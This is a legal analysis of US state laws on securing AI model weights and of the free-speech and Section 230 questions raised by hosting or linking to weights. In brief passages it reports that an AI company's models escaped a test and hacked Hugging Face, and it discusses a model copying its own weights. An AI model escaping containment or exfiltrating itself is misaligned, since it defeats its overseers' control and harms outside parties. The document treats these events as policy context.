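California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require large developers to publish a safety framework that covers "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" by insiders or outsiders. The quoted wording appears in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy in a database of AI laws; the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the RAISE Act; and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. New York's wording was unchanged in October 2026, according to Public.Law's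 *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*.

| Law | What the developer must do with its framework | What the framework must contain on weight security | Start of the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | "write, implement, comply with" and publish it | A description of how the developer "approaches" it | Already in force |
| New York RAISE Act | The same | A description "in detail" of how the developer "handles" it | January 1, 2027 |
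| Illinois SB 315 | The same | A description of how the developer "approaches" it | January 1, 2028 |

These laws require a developer to describe its security and then follow that description, but none sets a minimum level of security. Suppose a company's framework says that two people must approve every copy of its weights, and an engineer makes a copy alone. The company has violated its framework, and New York's attorney general could seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. If the company had promised only to use passwords, the same copying might not break any promise, although the weights would be easier to steal.

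A direct duty to secure weights would let a court or regulator decide whether passwords were enough. New York's original law came closer to such a duty. It required a safety protocol with "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). In March 2026, the governor signed an amendment that repealed this version before it took effect.

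Illinois goes further than the other two states by requiring a yearly audit. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls it the first state to do so. An outside auditor must assess the developer's internal controls and report whether the developer has substantially complied, which makes it harder for a developer to hide that it isn't keeping its promises. But the auditor judges the developer largely by standards the developer wrote.

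California may move towards a real minimum security requirement. After its models escaped a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI asked the state in August 2026 to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that the state published recommendations in November that included safety and security standards for developers.

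The phrase "unreleased model weights" is slightly ambiguous. It could mean weights that the developer has not released, or the weights of a model that nobody outside the company can use yet. The second reading would exclude popular hosted models, whose weights a thief might want most. The first reading is better because all three laws define "model weight" as a single term, so "unreleased" describes the weights rather than the model.

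The laws are also written on the assumption that open release is lawful. They define deploying a model to include making it available for "copying", and a developer may publish the required report on the day it deploys the model. A framework restricts release only if the developer writes that into it. For example, if a company's framework promised never to post the weights of a model that can break into networks, posting them would violate the framework unless the company had changed the promise first.

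The Supreme Court allowed a lawsuit over a similar promise in *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), after two newspapers named a source they had promised to keep anonymous. The newspapers chose to make their promise, whereas the state makes developers write a framework. Still, no state requires developers to promise to keep weights closed.

The duty to publish the framework raises the separate problem of compelled disclosure, which Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) discuss in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*.

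The three laws are weaker on reporting a theft. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, but a theft of weights in itself counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service stole a company's best model, the company might have nothing to report under that provision until someone used the model to hurt people.

### What securing weights involves

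A company has to load its weights onto many chips to serve its customers, so it cannot keep them locked away. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report for the think tank RAND, Sella Nevo and colleagues identified 38 ways to attack model weights, from bribery to exploiting unknown software flaws. They also defined five security levels, each based on the attackers it could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it could probably stop | Rough size of the attack |
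|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The top priorities of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

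The report first advises companies to limit access to the weights by keeping them on a few monitored systems and cutting the number of people who can reach them. It also recommends hiring outside experts to attack the company's defences, and using chips that keep the weights encrypted in memory while the model runs. According to the report, SL5 would take years to reach and would need help from national security agencies.

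Developers can slow the theft of weights by limiting outgoing traffic, because the files are so large. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills 2 terabytes. A thief could copy it over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection in about four and a half hours. If the company capped outgoing traffic at 10 megabits per second, the theft would take more than 18 days, which gives the security team time to notice. The capped connection could still carry about 300 answers of 4,000 characters every second. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it was introducing such limits.

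Insiders are harder to stop because they need some access to do their jobs. In 2024 federal prosecutors charged a Google engineer with taking hundreds of confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres. According to the indictment, he pasted the contents into a notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Requiring two people to approve each transfer makes this kind of theft harder, as long as the rule covers every way data can leave the company's systems.

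A model can also be an insider threat, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. The state laws refer to "internal or external parties", and it is unclear whether that phrase includes an AI agent that copies its own weights. But the laws separately require frameworks to address models that circumvent oversight inside the company.

A state that wanted a real minimum could, for example, require SL3 from any company whose model passed a certain test. The cost alone would not create a free speech problem, but strict limits on copying could keep outside researchers from studying an unreleased model. The present laws avoid this by forbidding only "unauthorized" transfers, which appears to let the developer decide who may have a copy. If an official had to approve each transfer, the duty would start to resemble an export licence.

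### When a security duty becomes a ban

A statute might require developers to "prevent any outside party from obtaining" the weights of a powerful model, with no exception for deliberate release. A developer that posted its weights would break this law, as would one that left its servers open. A judge might read an exception into the statute to avoid the constitutional question, as the Ninth Circuit read the arms export law narrowly in *Edler*.

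If the wording ruled that out, she would have to treat the statute as a ban on publishing. After *Chiles*, the government could not escape the First Amendment by calling the ban a security measure. A court that followed *Corley* would apply intermediate scrutiny as long as the government objected only to what the model can do. To justify the ban, the government would need evidence about the effects of open release. Evidence that thieves are dangerous would not be enough, because a thief may use a stolen model in secret, whereas an open release also gives it to researchers and defenders.

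California's vetoed SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, contained a better-known example. Before training a model, a developer would have had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown." The final version defined a full shutdown to cover only training and the copies and modified versions that the developer controlled, though people often describe the bill as covering every copy. In June 2026, Anthropic showed that a company can do this with a hosted model when it turned off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. A developer of open weights could have complied too, because it does not control the copies that other people download and would not have had to shut them down.

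A law that covered every copy would be a ban on open release. Weights are only numbers, so the developer cannot shut off a copy remotely. The developer could write inference code that runs only when the developer's server authorizes it, but users could load the same weights with different code.

Such a law would probably be content-neutral, since it would apply regardless of what the model outputs. It would also avoid the problem of official discretion raised in *Bernstein*, if no official had to approve the shutdown plan. Its weakness is that it would forbid the release of harmless models along with dangerous ones. The government would have a better chance if the law applied only to models shown to be capable of causing serious damage by themselves, and if there were evidence that developers need to recall such models. *Junger* suggests that a court should ask for that evidence, although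 the court in *Corley* asked for less.

A security duty can also discourage release even if it doesn't mention release. Under SB 1047, a developer's protections had to be reasonably designed to prevent "unauthorized access, misuse, or unsafe modifications", as Inside Global Tech summarises the bill. Anyone who downloads open weights can fine-tune them. If a court held the developer responsible for what strangers did to their own copies, a cautious company would keep its weights private. The company could defend itself by arguing that its protections were reasonably designed, but it might not want to test that defence in court.

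A developer could compare itself to the bookseller in *Smith v. California*, because it would be liable for every modification of its model, as he was for every book. As with the capability rule, the level of scrutiny would depend on whether the law targeted modified models that carry out attacks or ones that explain them.

New York and Illinois also forbid a large developer to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model, whether openly released or hosted, without first filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. The statement mostly identifies the company and its owners, so the requirement is closer to registering a business than to getting a censor's approval for a film. But both laws let the agency decide what other information to require. If an agency refused to accept a filing until it was satisfied with the developer's security, registration would become licensing.

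### *Bartnicki* and a stranger with stolen weights

Weights sometimes leak even when a developer restricts access to them. In early 2023 Meta released the weights of its first LLaMA models only to researchers it had approved. Within about a week, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the weights on the message board 4chan.

Suppose an engineer steals the weights of a secret model and uploads them to a file-sharing site. A blogger who has never met him downloads the file and reposts it with an article accusing the company of hiding the model's ability to break into networks. A free speech defence would probably fail for the engineer, because he took the weights himself. The blogger might rely on *Bartnicki v. Vopper*.

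That case began with a dispute over teachers' pay in Pennsylvania in 1993. Someone illegally recorded a phone call in which a union president talked about blowing off the front porches of school board members. The recording turned up in the mailbox of a local opponent of the union, who gave it to a radio host, Frederick Vopper. Federal and state law made it illegal to disclose a call that one had reason to know someone had illegally intercepted. The Supreme Court protected both men, six to three. It gave weight to three facts:

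- They had played no part in the interception.
- They had obtained the recording lawfully.
- The conversation was about a matter of public concern.

The blogger played no part in the theft, though she would lose this advantage if she had paid the engineer or told him what to take. It is less certain that she obtained the file lawfully. Under trade secret law, acquiring a secret you know was stolen can be wrongful, and she downloaded the file deliberately, whereas the tape simply arrived in the mailbox.

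Public concern is the hardest requirement for the blogger to meet. The model's hidden ability to hack matters to the public, but people cannot learn of it by reading the weights, as they could learn of the threat in *Bartnicki* by listening to the recording. Judge Krause distinguished *Bartnicki* from the gun files on similar grounds. The blogger could answer that the weights let others check her accusation, just as the university laboratory hoped to let others check its paper. The company would reply that she could publish her test results instead.

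*Bartnicki* is also narrower than the vote suggests. The Court expressly left open whether the government could punish the disclosure of trade secrets. The majority would also have had only four votes without Justices Stephen Breyer and Sandra Day O'Connor. Breyer wrote in a concurrence, which O'Connor joined, that the speakers had little legitimate interest in keeping a threat of violence private. A company has a much stronger interest in keeping its weights private.

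### *Bunner* and the loss of secrecy

*DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* fits the blogger's position more closely. Andrew Bunner learned of DeCSS from an online discussion and posted it on his website, he said, to help Linux users. He had not taken the DVD keys from the licensed player himself. The association that licensed CSS sued him for disclosing its trade secrets. A trial judge ordered him to remove the program but left him free to discuss and criticise CSS.

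The California Supreme Court allowed such an order in 2003, assuming that CSS was still a trade secret and that Bunner knew or should have known that someone had obtained it improperly. Justice Janice Rogers Brown concluded that the order burdened no more speech than necessary to serve an important interest. She distinguished *Bartnicki* because the keys and algorithm were technical details that people did not need in order to debate the encryption of DVDs.

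On that reasoning, a court could order the blogger to take down the weights but leave her article online. She knows that the file is stolen, since her article is about a secret model. Her best reply would be that the weights are the evidence for her accusation, whereas nobody needed CSS's keys to understand the dispute about DVDs. A judge would be more likely to accept this argument if nobody outside the company could test the model and the company denied that it could break into networks.

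The later ruling in *Bunner* would help her more. An appeals court threw out the order in 2004, reasoning that DeCSS had already spread too widely to still be secret when the trial judge issued the order. The court added that something posted online can remain secret, for instance if the posting is obscure and soon disappears. The company therefore has a good case for an order if the blogger reposts the weights an hour after the engineer uploads them, but it may have no secret left to protect if she does so a month later, after thousands of people have copied the file.

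Trade secret law also requires the owner to make reasonable efforts to keep the secret. A company that let hundreds of employees copy its weights freely might fail this test. If the company had promised tight controls in its published framework and ignored them, the framework could become evidence against it.

The owner also has to want to sue. In January 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked a version of a Mistral model, and Mistral's chief executive responded by suggesting that the person who posted it might credit the company. A government that feared such a model could not rely on a lawsuit from a company that did not object to the leak.

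The government might instead pass a law against knowingly reposting stolen weights of models that can carry out cyberattacks. Such a law would still work after the weights were no longer secret. *Corley* would support treating it as content-neutral, and Judge Newman's opinion in that case did not require proof that removing one copy of DeCSS would reduce piracy. But the law in *Bartnicki* was also content-neutral, and the Supreme Court still did not allow its use against people who had revealed a threat of violence. The blogger would have her strongest claim to the same protection if the company had lied about a danger to the public and the weights were the only way to prove it.

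## Can sites that host or link to weights be enjoined or held liable?

A court can probably order a site to stop linking to weights that a valid law bans, if the site's owner knows the link leads to those weights and wants people to get them. It is harder to hold a repository liable for weights that its users upload, because Section 230, a federal statute, protects it from most claims under state law. Section 230 does not block federal prosecutions, so Congress could make repositories liable in a way that California or New York probably could not.

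### Corley's links

Corley replaced DeCSS with links to other copies and urged more people to post the program. Judge Kaplan saw this as a deliberate attempt to defeat his first order, although it did not violate the order's wording. The studios asked the judge to forbid the links too.

Kaplan compared a link to a road sign but noted that clicking a link also takes the reader to the destination. Because a link both conveys information and performs a function, he applied the *O'Brien* test, as he had to DeCSS itself. He found the ban on links harder to justify. The studios could sue the sites that carried DeCSS, so an order against links would matter mostly for links to foreign sites beyond an American court's reach. He also worried that site owners would stop linking if the law punished them for whatever a linked page turned out to contain, and that a site with DeCSS might also carry plenty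 of lawful material.

He found his answer in libel law. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a public official who sues for libel has had to prove that the publisher knew a statement was false or seriously doubted it. Kaplan likewise refused to forbid or punish a link to circumvention technology without clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases, that the people responsible for the link:

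1. know at the relevant time that the forbidden material is on the linked site,
2. know that it is circumvention technology that nobody may lawfully offer, and
3. create or maintain the link for the purpose of spreading that technology.

To judge purpose, he would consider whether a site advertised its links as a way to get DeCSS, and whether a link led straight to the program or only to the home page of a large site. Corley failed on every point. He had first promoted DeCSS as a way to get free films, and he kept the links up to frustrate the court. Under this test, an activist could break the law by publishing a link that a newspaper could publish legally.

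In *Universal v. Corley*, the Second Circuit upheld the ban on links without adopting Kaplan's test. Judge Newman agreed that the ban was content-neutral because it regulated what a link does. Corley had argued that the studios must prove he meant to cause harm, and that a court may forbid a link only if it could forbid a magazine from printing the same address. Newman rejected both arguments. But the studios and the government had accepted Kaplan's three requirements for the purposes of this case, so he did not decide whether the First Amendment requires a test that strict. Trial judges in New York must therefore reject Corley's two arguments, but may require less than Kaplan did.

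Newman's distinction between links and print is not entirely convincing. At the hearing, the judges asked whether a court could stop a newspaper from printing the addresses of shops that sell obscene books. Newman thought the comparison failed because a court can act against a shop before it sells many books, whereas a linked file can spread worldwide before anyone acts. Yet he noted that reaching a site from a plain-text address takes only four clicks instead of one. He also read Kaplan's order as concerned with clickable links, so Corley could apparently have posted the same addresses as plain text.

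### Why knowledge matters

*Smith v. California* (1959) shows the danger of punishing intermediaries without proof of knowledge. Eleazar Smith was convicted of keeping an obscene book in his shop under a Los Angeles ordinance that did not require proof that he knew the book's contents. The Supreme Court reasoned that a bookseller facing such a law would sell only the books he had inspected, which would keep lawful books from the public too. The Court did not decide how much a bookseller must know before a state may punish him.

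A model repository is even less able to inspect the files it hosts. The largest, Hugging Face, passed a million models in 2024, and reading a file of weights would not show whether the model can break into a network. A repository that was liable for every dangerous upload would probably accept files only from well-known companies.

Kaplan wrote his test for links, and Corley's own posting raised no such difficulty because he had chosen to put DeCSS on his site. A repository that stores other people's uploads falls between the two. Unlike a linker, it supplies the file itself, but it may know as little about the file as Smith knew about his book. A court that followed *Smith* would require proof of knowledge for a repository as well, though not necessarily of purpose.

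The simplest way to give a repository knowledge is to write to it, but the Constitution also limits what officials may write. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors letters listing titles it considered objectionable and reminding them that it could recommend prosecution. One distributor stopped selling the listed books. The Supreme Court held that this was an unlawful prior restraint, although the distributor was legally free to ignore the letters. Under that reasoning, an official may tell a repository what the law forbids but may not use threats to get lawful weights removed.

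### What Section 230 covers

Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, gives websites more protection than the Constitution does. It does not treat a site as the publisher or speaker of material that someone else provides, even after the site receives a complaint. Most state-law claims over such material therefore fail, and courts have also used the statute to block state prosecutions. The statute can also block removal orders. In 2018 the California Supreme Court refused to make Yelp delete reviews that a trial judge had found defamatory, although the justices in the majority did not agree on their reasons.

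No court appears to have decided whether Section 230 protects a host of model weights. It probably does, because the statute covers "information" and courts have applied it to sites that distribute software. Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now* reports that in September 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed claims over cryptocurrency scam apps in Google's app store under Section 230, but let the plaintiffs revise their complaint.

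The statute leaves several gaps:

- Federal prosecutors can charge a host with a federal crime. Courts have generally not let private plaintiffs use this exception by pointing to a criminal statute in a civil lawsuit.
- Copyright and other intellectual property claims can go ahead. Trade secrets are more complicated. Congress provided that its 2016 trade secrets law does not count as an intellectual property law for this purpose, and the Ninth Circuit limits the exception to federal law, whereas the Third Circuit includes state law. A developer trying to remove stolen weights might therefore do better against a host in New Jersey than against one in California.
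- A site remains responsible for its own material. In 2024 the Third Circuit held that TikTok's automated recommendations were TikTok's own speech, so a repository that put a banned model on its list of suggestions might lose protection there for the suggestion.

If Congress made it a crime to distribute certain weights, Section 230 would not protect a repository that knowingly kept offering them. The repository's main defence would be the First Amendment. A state could enforce an identical law against the person who uploaded the weights, but it would have great difficulty enforcing it against the repository.

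### *Cox v. Sony* and secondary liability

Copyright is one of the exceptions to Section 230 immunity, but in 2026 the Supreme Court made it much harder to hold a service liable for its customers' infringement. Record labels accused the internet provider Cox of ignoring more than 163,000 notices about subscribers who downloaded songs illegally, and a jury awarded the labels $1 billion, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US Supreme Court sides with Cox Communications in landmark music piracy case*.

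The Court ruled for Cox on March 25. A provider is liable for a user's infringement only if it intended people to use its service for infringement. Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* explains that a copyright owner can show this intent by proving either that the provider induced the infringement or that it sold a service "tailored to infringement". Continuing to serve customers after a warning is not enough. AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026) explains that Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but would have kept other forms of secondary liability.

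The ruling should help a general repository if a novelist claims that a model's weights contain copies of her books and that users infringe her copyright by downloading them. Most of what the repository offers has nothing to do with infringement. The ruling helps less if she argues that the repository itself makes and distributes copies, which would be direct infringement.

*Cox* is less relevant to a law against releasing dangerous weights, because the Court was interpreting copyright law and legislatures can set a different standard for other wrongs within the limits of the First Amendment. A statute that forbids anyone to "distribute" certain weights might also apply directly to a repository, because it sends the file to each user who asks for it. Still, both *Cox* and Kaplan's test protect an intermediary that knows about wrongdoing but does not want it.

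### California's suit against gun-file sites

California's February 2026 lawsuit against CTRLPew tests how far a state can reach beyond its borders to stop the distribution of files. The defendants are two Florida companies, CTRLPew and the Gatalog Foundation, and three men who the state says run them. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that their websites lead to files for more than 150 designs of guns and illegal accessories. The state used one of these designs to print the frame of a Glock-style pistol in about seven and a half hours, and an agent assembled a working gun in another hour.

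The complaint relies on two statutes with different standards of knowledge. One applies to a person who "knowingly" distributes gun-making code to anyone in California who lacks a manufacturer's licence, with a few exceptions such as the police. The other, in effect since January 2026, covers anyone who "knowingly, willfully, or recklessly" promotes or facilitates the illegal manufacture of guns. Recklessness is easier to prove than the purpose Kaplan required. California seeks an injunction and up to $25,000 from each defendant for each violation of either statute.

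The two websites do not store the files but link to them on Odysee, a video and file-sharing platform, which California did not sue. California gave no reason in its complaint, but Section 230 would have been an obvious obstacle. Their linking differs from Corley's because California alleges that the defendants control the Odysee accounts and approve every file. If so, they know exactly what their links lead to. As evidence of purpose, the state cites merchandise with messages urging customers to print one of everything and "laugh on the grave of gun control".

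Before it can decide any of this, the San Francisco court needs jurisdiction over defendants in Florida. Running a website that Californians can visit is usually not enough, so the state looked for evidence that the defendants had targeted California. It found a rifle design advertised as "California Compliant", stickers mocking California's gun laws, and terms of service that direct Californian users to a state agency. According to AmmoLand, CTRLPew says it has no premises in California and runs no advertising directed at the state, and its owner, Alexander Holladay, has not visited since 2008.

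CTRLPew's countersuit in Florida raises the opposite question of whether California's officials must defend themselves there. When the Fifth Circuit let Defense Distributed sue New Jersey's attorney general in Texas, it stressed that he had "intentionally mailed the cease-and-desist letter into Texas", according to New Jersey Globe's *Gun company can sue Grewal in Texas federal appellate court rules*. California's officials can answer that they sued in their own courts. As of early December 2026, neither court appears to have decided whether California can hold the Florida defendants liable.

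California could probably reach a large AI repository more easily than CTRLPew, since the repository may have staff or paying customers there. The repository could comply with a law like California's by blocking visitors from that state, as Defense Distributed does for New Jersey, but someone in Nevada could still download the weights and send them to a friend in Los Angeles.

The dispute may yet affect hosts. Crump (2026), in *CTRLPEW Expands Federal Lawsuit, Accuses California Of Policing 3D Gun Speech*, reports the plaintiffs' claim that California has asked for a preliminary injunction reaching third-party platforms and hosts. The order sought in the original complaint would cover the defendants and people acting in concert with them. A court order normally binds only the parties and those who help them break it, so a platform that carries on its usual business has a good argument that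 it isn't bound. But many platforms would remove the files anyway to avoid a dispute. Holladay says he has stopped publishing new designs, partly because he fears takedowns.

### One repository, four items

Suppose a state forbids anyone to distribute the weights of a model called Heron, or any modified version that can still break into computer networks by itself. Users of a repository have posted the original weights, a compressed copy under another name, a version fine-tuned to answer tax questions, and a page of torrent links to Heron. The state's attorney general sends the repository a letter that identifies only the original weights.

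Section 230 would probably defeat a state lawsuit against the repository over all four. Kaplan's test would matter if Congress had passed the same ban as a federal crime, or if the state sued the users. Applied to the repository on the day the letter arrives, it gives these results:

| Item | Knows it is there? | Knows it is unlawful? | Wants to spread it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | Yes | Probably, since the law names the model | Not shown merely by hosting it |
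| Compressed copy | Not until someone identifies it | Not yet | No |
| Tax version | Perhaps, if its page names Heron as the starting point | Not without a test of what it can still do | No |
| Torrent links | Not until someone reports the page | Not yet | No, though the page's author may |

The original is the state's best case, but even there the last requirement is a problem for the state. By purpose, Kaplan meant a wish to get the forbidden thing to people, which is more than the spreading a repository does with every file it holds. A repository that leaves Heron up for two days while its lawyers read the statute has shown no such wish. A judge could infer one if the repository put Heron on its front page with the words "download before the ban", or kept it up for months after losing in court.

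A repository may not know that it hosts a forbidden file if the file has been compressed. Sites often recognise such files by a fingerprint, a short number calculated from the file's contents, and compression changes those contents. The program below takes a slightly more precise version of the earlier spam filter, compresses it by rounding its weights, and prints both versions, each with a crude fingerprint.

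```python
original = [2.1, 0.9, -1.8]
compressed = [round(w) for w in original]

for weights in [original, compressed]:
    print(weights, sum(str(weights).encode()))
```

It prints this:

```
[2.1, 0.9, -1.8] 828
[2, 1, -2] 530
```

Both versions classify the earlier message from a stranger as spam, with scores of 5.1 and 5, but a site searching for the fingerprint 828 would miss the second version. Real fingerprints are far longer and have the same weakness. If the repository's own software had made the copy, the repository would know about it and would have a weaker claim that someone else had provided the file.

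Fine-tuning creates a different uncertainty, because training Heron on tax questions might leave its hacking ability intact or damage it, and the repository can't tell which from the file's name. The state could supply test results with its letter. Otherwise it would be asking the repository to test every model derived from Heron, which comes close to what the Court objected to in *Smith*.

The torrent page is closest to the links Kaplan considered. Clicking on a torrent link opens a program that finds other people who have the file and downloads pieces from them. In one way, a ban on such a link is easier to defend than the ban in *Corley*. Newman admitted that forbidding Corley's links also cut readers off from lawful material on the linked sites, though he answered that those sites could fix this by deleting DeCSS. A torrent link to Heron leads only to Heron, so banning it wouldn't block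 other material. Kaplan's main reason for doubting that an order against links was needed was that the central site could be sued instead, but a torrent has no central site for the state to sue.

The author's purpose would still decide the case. If she titled the page "Get Heron here", she would be in Corley's position. If she were a security researcher listing where copies had appeared so that others could track them, the state would struggle to prove that she wanted to spread the model.

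### When copies are already everywhere

By the time a judge rules, thousands of people may already have Heron. Corley argued that such wide copying made an injunction against posting DeCSS futile, and Kaplan admitted that the argument troubled him. His main answer was that if wide copying defeated an injunction, every defendant would have a reason to get others to copy the file before the hearing, as Corley had done. Kaplan added that a court can stop someone from setting fire to a pasture even if a wildfire is already coming. An injunction could still limit copying, because a visitor to Corley's busy site might not have found DeCSS anywhere else.

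In the Second Circuit, Newman upheld the ban on links because a program can spread everywhere at once, but for the same reason, removing one link afterwards may achieve little. Under Chief Judge Martin's version of intermediate scrutiny in *Junger*, the government would have to show that the order directly reduces the harm. Kaplan's point about incentives is a good reason to punish people like Corley who deliberately spread copies, but it gives little reason to act against a repository that had nothing to do with the spread.

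An order against a repository is more useful for weights than it was for DeCSS because weights are much larger than the DeCSS source code, which people printed on T-shirts. The 2-terabyte model described earlier would take about 44 hours to download over a 100-megabit-per-second home connection, and somebody has to pay to store and send files that large. If the biggest repositories removed Heron, many casual users would give up. Compression and torrents reduce this advantage, since a copy a quarter of the size would arrive in about 11 hours and torrents divide the cost among many people.

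How much an order achieves also depends on the kind of harm. Film piracy causes many small losses, so an order that stopped half the downloads might save the studios roughly half the money. Phishing works in much the same way. But if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, one determined user could cause most of the damage, and that user would be the most likely to keep searching after the first repository removed the file. *Corley* is therefore a better precedent for taking down a tool for mass fraud than the most dangerous models, unless the state can act in the first few hours after release.
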